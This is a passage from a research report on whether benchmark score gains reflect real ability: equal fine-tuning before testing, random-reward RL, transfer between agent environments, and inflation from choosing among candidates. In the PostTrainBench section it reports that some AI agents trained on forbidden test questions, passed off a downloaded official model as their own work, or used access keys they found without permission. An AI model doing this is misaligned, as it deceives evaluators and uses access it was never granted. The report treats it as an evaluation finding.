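Newer models' gains in compute efficiency look much smaller when all models are equally prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of compute, first for the older models and then for all of them. The area between the two curves, which measures progress since November 2023, shrank to about a sixth of its size after they fine-tuned all the models equally.

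Other estimates of efficiency don't make this adjustment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares later models with Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four to five each year. The 95% intervals are wide, from 2 to 10 for one family and from 1 to 10 for the other. Some of this gain may come from better test preparation, since the capability numbers are based on ordinary benchmark scores. The sixfold reduction can't be applied directly to this estimate because the two studies measure progress in different units and on different benchmarks.

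The same doubt applies to research on training data. DCLM-Baseline, the quality filter used as the baseline in the Apple experiments, uses a popular post-training data set as its example of good text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such "high-quality" collections may do well partly because they contain more data that resembles test tasks. If so, a compute multiplier over unfiltered text partly measures how much sooner the model trains on such data, and it would shrink if every model trained on similar data before the test.

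Some progress doesn't appear in these comparisons. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 closely matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta had used about the same compute to train each, so the regression shows no progress, even though the smaller model is much cheaper to run. The regression also holds compute fixed, while developers kept increasing it. A newer model trained with ten times its predecessor's compute would still be better after equal preparation.

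### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger models improve sharply past some size. Such jumps make it hard to predict a large model's abilities from small models. On MMLU, a standard example, scores stay near 25% over a wide range of model sizes and then start to climb.

In the regression, c is the value of log C at which scores begin to rise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on MMLU-style questions and refitted the regression at several points during fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, scores began to rise at about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, the scale of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model.

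Practice had therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of about 17. Training on the 64,000 questions, at roughly 300 tokens each, used less than one ten-thousandth of the smaller model's pretraining compute. Small models evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't express it by choosing a letter. The sudden rise in ordinary scores came partly from larger models learning the answer format.

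Scores also became easier to predict from compute. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after. GSM8K showed a similar change, though in that case fine-tuning may have taught the models the ability the test is meant to measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier attributed sharp rises in performance to the scoring rule. Accuracy gives no credit to a model that moves from 5% to 40% confidence in the right answer, so steady improvement can look like a jump. They therefore proposed the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities. On multiple-choice MMLU, the sharp rise remained with the Brier score. It disappeared with the cloze format, even with accuracy as the measure.

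This evidence covers a few benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, and doesn't rule out sudden gains in other abilities. It does give developers a practical way to forecast performance on a task, by fine-tuning a series of small models on it and extrapolating the trend to larger ones.

### Preparing 61 models for 24 benchmarks

The obvious remedy is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's own training data before testing it, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

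They measured how far two benchmarks agree about the order of models with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Under ordinary testing, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, which means two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After equal preparation, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

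Before preparation, even benchmarks of the same skill ranked models differently. The τ between two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, was 0.55, and it rose to 0.84 after preparation. NQ-Open, where models answer factual questions in their own words, had looked like an outlier, but its average τ with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Much of the models' apparent specialisation therefore came from differences in their preparation for each test.

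But fine-tuning might have made the models artificially alike. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, online discussions and research papers written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the results before any fine-tuning predicted the rankings after it well (average τ 0.78), so the rankings seem to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

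The agreement is partly due to the wide range of model sizes. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and the smallest had 70 million, so the largest would score higher on any reasonable test. Choosing between two good models of similar size is harder. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The method may work less well on tests like those.

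### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training data, and the choice of a substitute affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16% depending on the source. An evaluator could unintentionally favour some models by picking data that suits them.

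Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two steps. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected form. It then attempts each test question 32 times, and training rewards the attempts that give the most common answer, without using the correct answers.

Although this method trains models on test questions, every model gets the same treatment, so none gains an advantage from access to the questions. In one check, models trained on half of MATH500 scored nearly the same on the other half. This rules out memorising particular questions, though the models could still have learned habits that only help on MATH500.

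Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher, but the difference almost vanished after equal preparation. Raw scores can be very misleading. The base version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.6% on MATH500 and its tuned version scored 50.0%, but after preparation they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

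The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead. DeepSeek had trained them to imitate a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this improved their reasoning in a way that practice on the test doesn't. A real difference between models can thus remain after equal preparation, at least when it is large.

The comparison may understate the tuned models' gains for two reasons. The scores before preparation came from papers by other teams, who used their own test harnesses. In the tests after preparation, the researchers cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, which is very short for a model that reasons at length.

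The study also tested open models from 2025 on a benchmark that asks for a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors. Raw scores can apparently understate a model's ability on an unfamiliar task as well as overstate it on a popular one.

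The first step was essential on this benchmark. Without it, one small model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because the training rewarded agreement and always giving the same answer produces perfect agreement.

### Where equal preparation doesn't reach

None of these studies covers a frontier model. The newest of the 56 models compared dates from June 2024, before developers made long reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning part of normal training. The comparison is good evidence about how open models from 2023 and 2024 perform on MMLU and GSM8K, but it doesn't show how much of the later progress came from test preparation. The tests of tuned reasoning models are closer to current practice, but those models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

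Outsiders who don't have a model's weights can fine-tune it only if the company offers fine-tuning through its own services. Some companies do, but Zhang and colleagues note that others do not make it easy. The researchers blame the companies for this and hope the method will give developers a reason to open their models to fine-tuning.

Newer kinds of benchmark are also harder to prepare models for. Rewarding the most common answer doesn't work for code, because two correct programs can look quite different, and Wang and Heckel haven't extended their method to agents. A tester could instead have each model practise on programming tasks with automatic graders. But Mechanize estimates $2,400 of compute per task, so 1,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million for each model compared, not including the price of the tasks themselves.

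Even for small models, the extra work adds a lot of time. Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes to run an ordinary test of a 600-million-parameter model on GSM8K. Their method took 6.6 times as long, and supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. Zhang and colleagues reply that a tester could run fewer benchmarks, because results on each one now better predict results on the others.

### When preparation is worth having

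A user might reasonably object that preparation is part of what makes a model good, since most people use a model as its developer ships it. If an older model can't do arithmetic, its potential to learn it from 600,000 fine-tuning examples doesn't help someone who needs an answer now.

Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend both kinds of test. An ordinary score measures how well a model performs as released, while a score after equal preparation measures how well it could perform once adapted. The second score matters more to a company that will adapt the model to its own work, or to a developer choosing a base model for post-training. A lead that a few hours of fine-tuning would erase isn't worth paying much for to them.

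The value of the preparation also depends on what the model practised. Practice on MMLU does little for most users, since few of them ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, but many benefit when a model learns to follow instructions or work through a calculation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train in general.

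### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Moritz Hardt, co-author of both Tübingen studies, gives a broader account in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Princeton University Press, October 2026). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet, competed on them for years, and made rapid progress, even though under statistical theory they should have kept the test sets locked away.

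Benchmark results have contributed to both a downturn and a boom in AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech recognition benchmark showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network's large win on ImageNet, an image classification test, set off the deep learning boom.

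Hardt attributes the success to rankings carrying over to new tests much better than scores do. Models that ranked high on ImageNet also ranked high on other image collections, even though their accuracy changed. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A benchmark like ImageNet can therefore identify the better method even if its scores poorly predict how often that method will be right on other data.

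That defence is weaker for language models because their developers train on different data, so a higher rank may not reflect a better design. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* warns that training aimed at a benchmark can change models' ranking as well as their scores. This happened on GSM8K, where giving all 56 models the same preparation moved them by 7.7 places on average and one of them by 21.

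Equal preparation addresses this problem but not two others that Hardt raises. First, developers now compare models by averages over many benchmarks, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which strong model comes first. Second, human graders are running out of questions they can mark reliably. Using one model to judge another helps less than it seems, because models favour answers like their own. When the judge is no better than the model it grades, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

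## Does reinforcement learning on benchmark-like tasks carry over to other tasks?

Supervised practice for one benchmark takes almost no compute, but RL can take more than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. If developers use much of that compute on tasks that resemble benchmarks, its value depends on whether the skills carry over to other work.

RL with automatic grading goes through the same cycle many times:

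1. The model makes several separate attempts at a task, often eight.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that task.
4. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.
5. The updated model starts on the next tasks.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the comparison is

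A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where R is the attempt's reward and A decides how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the cookie problem end in 6. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a grader, but no worked solutions. A benchmark with automatic grading already has both, so a developer can train a model on new tasks in the same format, using the same grader.

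DeepSeek trained its model on benchmark-like software repair tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how the company mined millions of bug reports and fixes from GitHub and had an AI agent set up the software for each. DeepSeek kept a task only if the original fix passed the kind of check that SWE-bench Verified uses, so the 24,667 tasks it used resemble the benchmark's, even if none of them is in the benchmark.

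DeepSeek also built tasks on a wider range of subjects. An AI agent collected data on a topic such as travel, wrote tools for searching the data, and devised a task along with a program to check the answer. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, on a budget that depends on the price of the second day's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

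### What people expect from this training

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) that he had lost trust in benchmarks because they are easy to turn into training environments. He called them "almost by construction verifiable environments" and wrote that laboratory teams inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks, so models improve sharply on similar tasks. But he also credits reinforcement learning with leading models to break problems into intermediate steps, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

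Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that researchers take ideas for RL training from the evaluations they want a new model to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, they will do better on evaluations than in ordinary use.

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 connects Sutskever's remark with benchmaxxing and argues that a developer can now train for a benchmark using only a description of the kind of question it contains. Regularly replacing the questions therefore gives little protection unless the kind of question changes too. But shash42 also thinks models handle many unfamiliar requests well, especially in coding, when a request combines things they have been trained to do.

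Other researchers expect training on a wide range of tasks to produce general skill. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents fail in new settings because they have trained under too few sets of rules. It notes that developers use "environment scaling" for three practices: collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with different rules. A developer could do a lot of the first two without exposing the model to an unfamiliar tool or kind of feedback.

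People disagree partly over whether general capability is "deep", meaning that one underlying ability supports many skills, or "contingent", meaning that it depends on developers having trained each skill. Transfer experiments can at least show how far training on particular tasks affects performance on others.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions from a larger model and the other by RL, with rewards for correct final answers. They then tested both copies on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning.

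| Test | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

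RL on mathematics raised scores on every test in the table, including a 10.9-point gain in programming. Imitation raised the mathematics scores almost as much but severely damaged instruction following. Two developers could therefore train on the same problems and report similar gains on MATH500, even though only one of them had a better general model.

RL raised scores on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests by an average of 20.8 points, but most of that gain comes from ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, and both kinds of training raised that by more than 50 points, so the base model was probably giving answers in the wrong format. Without ACPBench, the average gain is 9.5 points.

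Huan and colleagues suggest that RL preserves other abilities because it changes the model less. They measured how far each kind of training shifted the model's internal activations, and RL caused the smallest shifts. But the size of the shift doesn't fully explain the difference in performance. On tasks that need little reasoning, the activations shifted by 36.9 units after RL and 38.2 after imitation, yet the average scores were 53.2 after RL and 21.1 after imitation.

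Learning an answer format can also look like transfer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims improved on MATH-500 from 13% to 55% after supervised training, then to 65% after RL, although its training included no problems from that benchmark. The researchers attribute the low starting score largely to the base model's failure to put its answers in the expected format. The 10 points gained during RL are therefore better evidence that the skill carried over than the earlier gain.

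### Random rewards

A higher score after RL doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
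| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The same random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

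The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* explains the effect by clipping, the same limit on each update that made contamination harder to detect. With clipping, random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20% either way, so the permitted band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. Under random rewards, the algorithm tends to push the probability back when it leaves the band. The probability can fall below 0.68 but can't exceed 1, so the algorithm only pushes it up. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, so the algorithm pushes its probability in both directions.

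Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its reasoning as Python code, which it can't run. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more during training with the flawed rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen model was mainly recalling test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the last 40% of the question. Neither model reproduced the rest of any problem from LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen model.

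To get problems that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions. They trained the Qwen model on expressions with five or ten steps. The answers often have long decimals, so an exact match is rare, and the researchers gave partial credit:

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The researchers add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model answers 100.4, the reward is about 0.8. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

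This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that contamination alone caused the gain on MATH-500, because the new experiment also changed the type of problem and the grading. For example, writing code instead of reasoning may help more with word problems than with long calculations.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models and argues that the training activates stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination fully explains the gain, and notes that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. But the gain appeared on MATH-500, so contamination could still explain it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the question open and lists model strength as a third possible explanation,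 besides clipping and contamination, because some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

The base model's reported score before RL may also be too low. Wu and colleagues found that Alibaba's official chat format sharply lowers the base model's scores, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only recovered what the model could do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same problem with several RL papers and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few solved examples in its prompt.

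Random rewards are a useful control, whatever causes the gains they produce. In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, training with correct grading gained 29.1 points, 7.7 more than training with random rewards, and the 7.7 is a more cautious estimate of what the model learned from the rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards to find out what a model can already do. Huan and colleagues had no random-reward control. Wu and colleagues saw similar recall in Qwen3 models, which casts some doubt on the MATH500 gains in the earlier table but less on the gains in other subjects.

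### From one agent environment to another

Agents have to learn an environment's rules as well as the skill it tests. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with a search engine. TextCraft has crafting tasks from Minecraft, ALFWorld has household chores, and BabyAI has simple tasks on a grid. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

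| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points, only about a twelfth as much, in the others. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of different training and test environments, so some skill did carry over.

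Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who used the hard tasks as a held-out test would see strong generalisation but still not know whether the agent could do tasks outside WebShop.

Whether training carries over seems to depend on the type of skill the agent learns. Training on SearchQA helped with WebShop because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI hurt performance in other environments. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list and failed in environments that didn't provide one.

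Training in several environments mostly added skills without erasing earlier ones. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft and still scored 86.3 on WebShop. But training in BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so a poorly suited environment can cancel earlier gains.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found worse transfer than Xi and colleagues did. The researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the other environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. Xi and colleagues started from a different model, which may explain some of the difference. Both studies used WebShop and ALFWorld, and in both, training on WebShop transferred better to other environments.

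Liu and colleagues found that how well training carried over to other tasks depended more on how much information the agent had to sort through and how far ahead it had to plan than on realism or similar wording. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, prepared agents better for simulated laboratory work than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

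Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the researchers also changed the environments themselves. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw, without changing the task, consistently improved its results in other environments. Having the model reason step by step during RL also helped preserve its other skills, though it didn't always improve the score in the training environment. A developer who looked only at that score could easily leave out both techniques.

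Transfer between two skills can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Gym-V* (2026), which uses visual tasks, reports that training on logic raised scores on its cognition tasks by 11.0 points, while training on cognition raised logic scores by 5.8. Some training lowered scores on other tasks because the model learned a default strategy that was wrong for them. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), RL on one of four subjects interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles.

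### Wider coverage

DeepSeek's results offer some support for the view that training on varied tasks produces general skill. The company took a version of V3.2 that had not yet been through RL and trained it only on the synthetic tasks, such as the trip to Hangzhou. Scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use. Tau2Bench uses customer service conversations, while MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test agents that use tools through a common software protocol. An earlier model whose RL covered only code and search did not improve on these tests.

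The comparison has two weaknesses. DeepSeek used different models for the two kinds of training, so variety was not the only thing that changed. The synthetic tasks also resemble the tests in form, because both require the agent to call unfamiliar functions and satisfy a list of conditions. The tools and environments in the tests were new to the model, so it learned more than how to do particular tasks, but the transfer was to a related benchmark, not to a different kind of work.

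Xiaomi reports the opposite result for code. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that RL on about 120,000 coding environments also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The environments included real bug reports, and Xiaomi's wider set of agent tasks covers terminal problems and web development, so Xiaomi may have used "code" more broadly than DeepSeek did. Both companies show these gains only as curves.

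Xiaomi's report also describes a "see-saw" effect, in which training one skill makes others worse. To limit it, the company trained separate specialist models by RL and then had a single model learn from all of them. The combined model improved from 89.3 to 94.1 on AIME 2025 and from 67.8 to 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing. Developers would have less need to train and combine specialists if training in one field reliably improved the others.

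In smaller experiments too, more varied training helped with tasks of the same general type. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models did better on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of calling functions correctly, as the number of tool-use training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase helped less than the first, but it added only 10 environments rather than 25. The researchers interpret the smaller gain as diminishing returns, though it is weak evidence for that.

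*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in one fictional world and tested them in others with entirely different facts. The agents did about as well in the new worlds, so they had learned to search and hadn't just memorised answers. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), small models trained mostly on varied synthetic tool-use tasks also improved at mathematics and search, although 4,000 of their training tasks came from a collection covering those subjects.

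None of these experiments settles whether benchmark-like RL competes with broader training. Most compare a trained model only with its earlier version, not with a model that received the same amount of broader training. DeepSeek's comparison comes closest to doing this, and in it, training on more varied tasks produced better results.

### Tuning a model for one benchmark

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured what a developer gets by training a model for a single benchmark. An AI agent was given a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 chip. It could use any training method and any data except the benchmark's test questions. The agent tuned a separate model for each of the 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

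At the speed assumed earlier, one chip performs about 9 × 10^18 FLOP in ten hours. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found programming exercises online, wrote a filter to remove copies of HumanEval questions, and cut its training data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 when training ran out of time. It raised Gemma-3-4B's HumanEval score from 0 to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees and up to $30 for the chip.

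The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the untouched base models and 51.1 for the companies' own tuned versions. With no training, the base models scored 18.1 when given a few solved examples in the prompt. Opus 4.6's advantage over this method came almost entirely from BFCL, where it scored 75.9 and the prompted base models scored 1.7. On the other six benchmarks, its scores ranged from 7 points below theirs to 3 points above.

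BFCL also produced the most striking wins over official models. An agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's tuned version scored 67%. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, against 84% for the official model. The part of BFCL used here requires a single function call with exactly the right values, so a model can gain a lot by learning one output format. Google had also trained its version for conversation, coding and many other uses.

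Newer agents do better but show the same pattern. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the same small base models:

| Benchmark | Tuned by the agent for this benchmark | Official model |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 75.0 | 82.2 |
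| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.6 | 49.2 |

The scores in the agent's column come from seven models, each specialised for one benchmark, while the official scores all come from a single model. The official model still scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks. Official post-training takes thousands of chip hours, and the teams behind it may be better at training models than the agents are. Still, tuning for one benchmark with little compute evidently can't reproduce most of these scores.

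The agents' methods are improving quickly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores, including one that uses reports on a model's weaknesses to decide what data to generate next. A developer could use such a system to automate much of the work that Karpathy and Sutskever describe.

Some agents trained on test questions, downloaded an official tuned model and submitted it as their own, or used access keys they found to generate data without permission. An AI judge checked runs for forbidden data or a substituted model, and any run it caught received the base model's score.

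Rank and colleagues tested each tuned model only on its target benchmark. The model that scored 89% on BFCL could therefore be better at function calling in general, or it could have lost the ability to hold a conversation. Running all seven benchmarks on each of the 28 tuned models would show which, and would take little compute compared with the training.

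## Can a score rise just because the benchmark is run during development?

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on anything like the benchmark, by testing many versions of a model on it and keeping the one that scores highest. Developers do this constantly, and for good reasons. They test checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intermediate points) during a long run, and they use scores to choose among data mixtures, learning rates, prompts and harnesses. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of 43 tasks for such decisions while developing Olmo 3, with one part for experiments on small models and another for mid-training and the final run.

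These choices pass information about the test to the model. Much of it is useful, since a mixture that scores higher is often a better one. The rest reflects luck, because any limited set of questions happens to suit some versions better than others.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions drawn from a large pool, and a model would answer 80% of the whole pool correctly. Its score on the 500 varies around 80 with a standard error of

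σ = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 points

The developer tests 20 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and picks the top scorer. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the winner's score will be too high by an average of

E = σ × m

where m is the expected largest value among 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87. That makes E about 3.3 points. The developer reports 83.3 for a model that would get 80 on fresh questions, and in ΔS = g + b the whole gain is b.

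Real candidates are more alike than this. Two checkpoints from the same run get mostly the same questions right, so a set of questions that suits one will usually suit the other. If ρ is the correlation between any two candidates' errors, each error has a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all 20 scores together and averages zero, so it gives the winner no advantage. Only the separate part does:

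E = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

At a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the excess halves to 1.7 points. For two models with 80% accuracy, that correlation means exactly one of them is right on about 40 of the 500 questions, compared with 160 if their errors were independent.

| Candidates tested | Excess with independent errors, in points | Excess at a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
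| 20 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Each additional candidate tested adds less to the expected inflation of the best score, but the number of questions has a large effect. On a 30-question test such as AIME 2025, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 7.3 points, and the best of 20 independent candidates would score about 14 points too high. Averaging over ten benchmarks of 500 questions each reduces the excess to about 1 point, which is a good reason to base decisions on averages.

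Candidates also differ in ability, so selection finds real improvements too. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the variation due to luck. On average, the best of 20 will then score about 4.7 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will reflect greater ability. The developer should still choose this model, but should expect it to score lower on new questions. The same arithmetic applies when a company tries several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and publishes the best one.

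### Repeated feedback

The calculation so far assumes that developers choose only once, at the end. In practice, they use each result to decide what to try next, which in theory can inflate the score much more.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard. A competitor has to label 4,000 items as 0 or 1 and knows nothing about them. They submit random guesses, keep the ones that score above 50%, and let these vote on each label. The vote adds up the small advantage that each kept guess has on the hidden labels. After 400 random guesses, the combined answer would score about 57% on the leaderboard and still 50% on any other items. The excess over 50% grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items.

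Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best and otherwise repeats the old score, so competitors learn little from small random differences. The leaderboard's worst-case error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and this bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

Blum and Hardt also examined a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and found little sign that repeated public scoring had inflated the results. The organisers scored 1,785 valid submissions publicly on 3,600 photographs and kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. The leading entries did slightly better on the hidden photographs than on the public ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

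### New photographs for an old test

ImageNet was a larger natural experiment, because researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test images for most of a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark.

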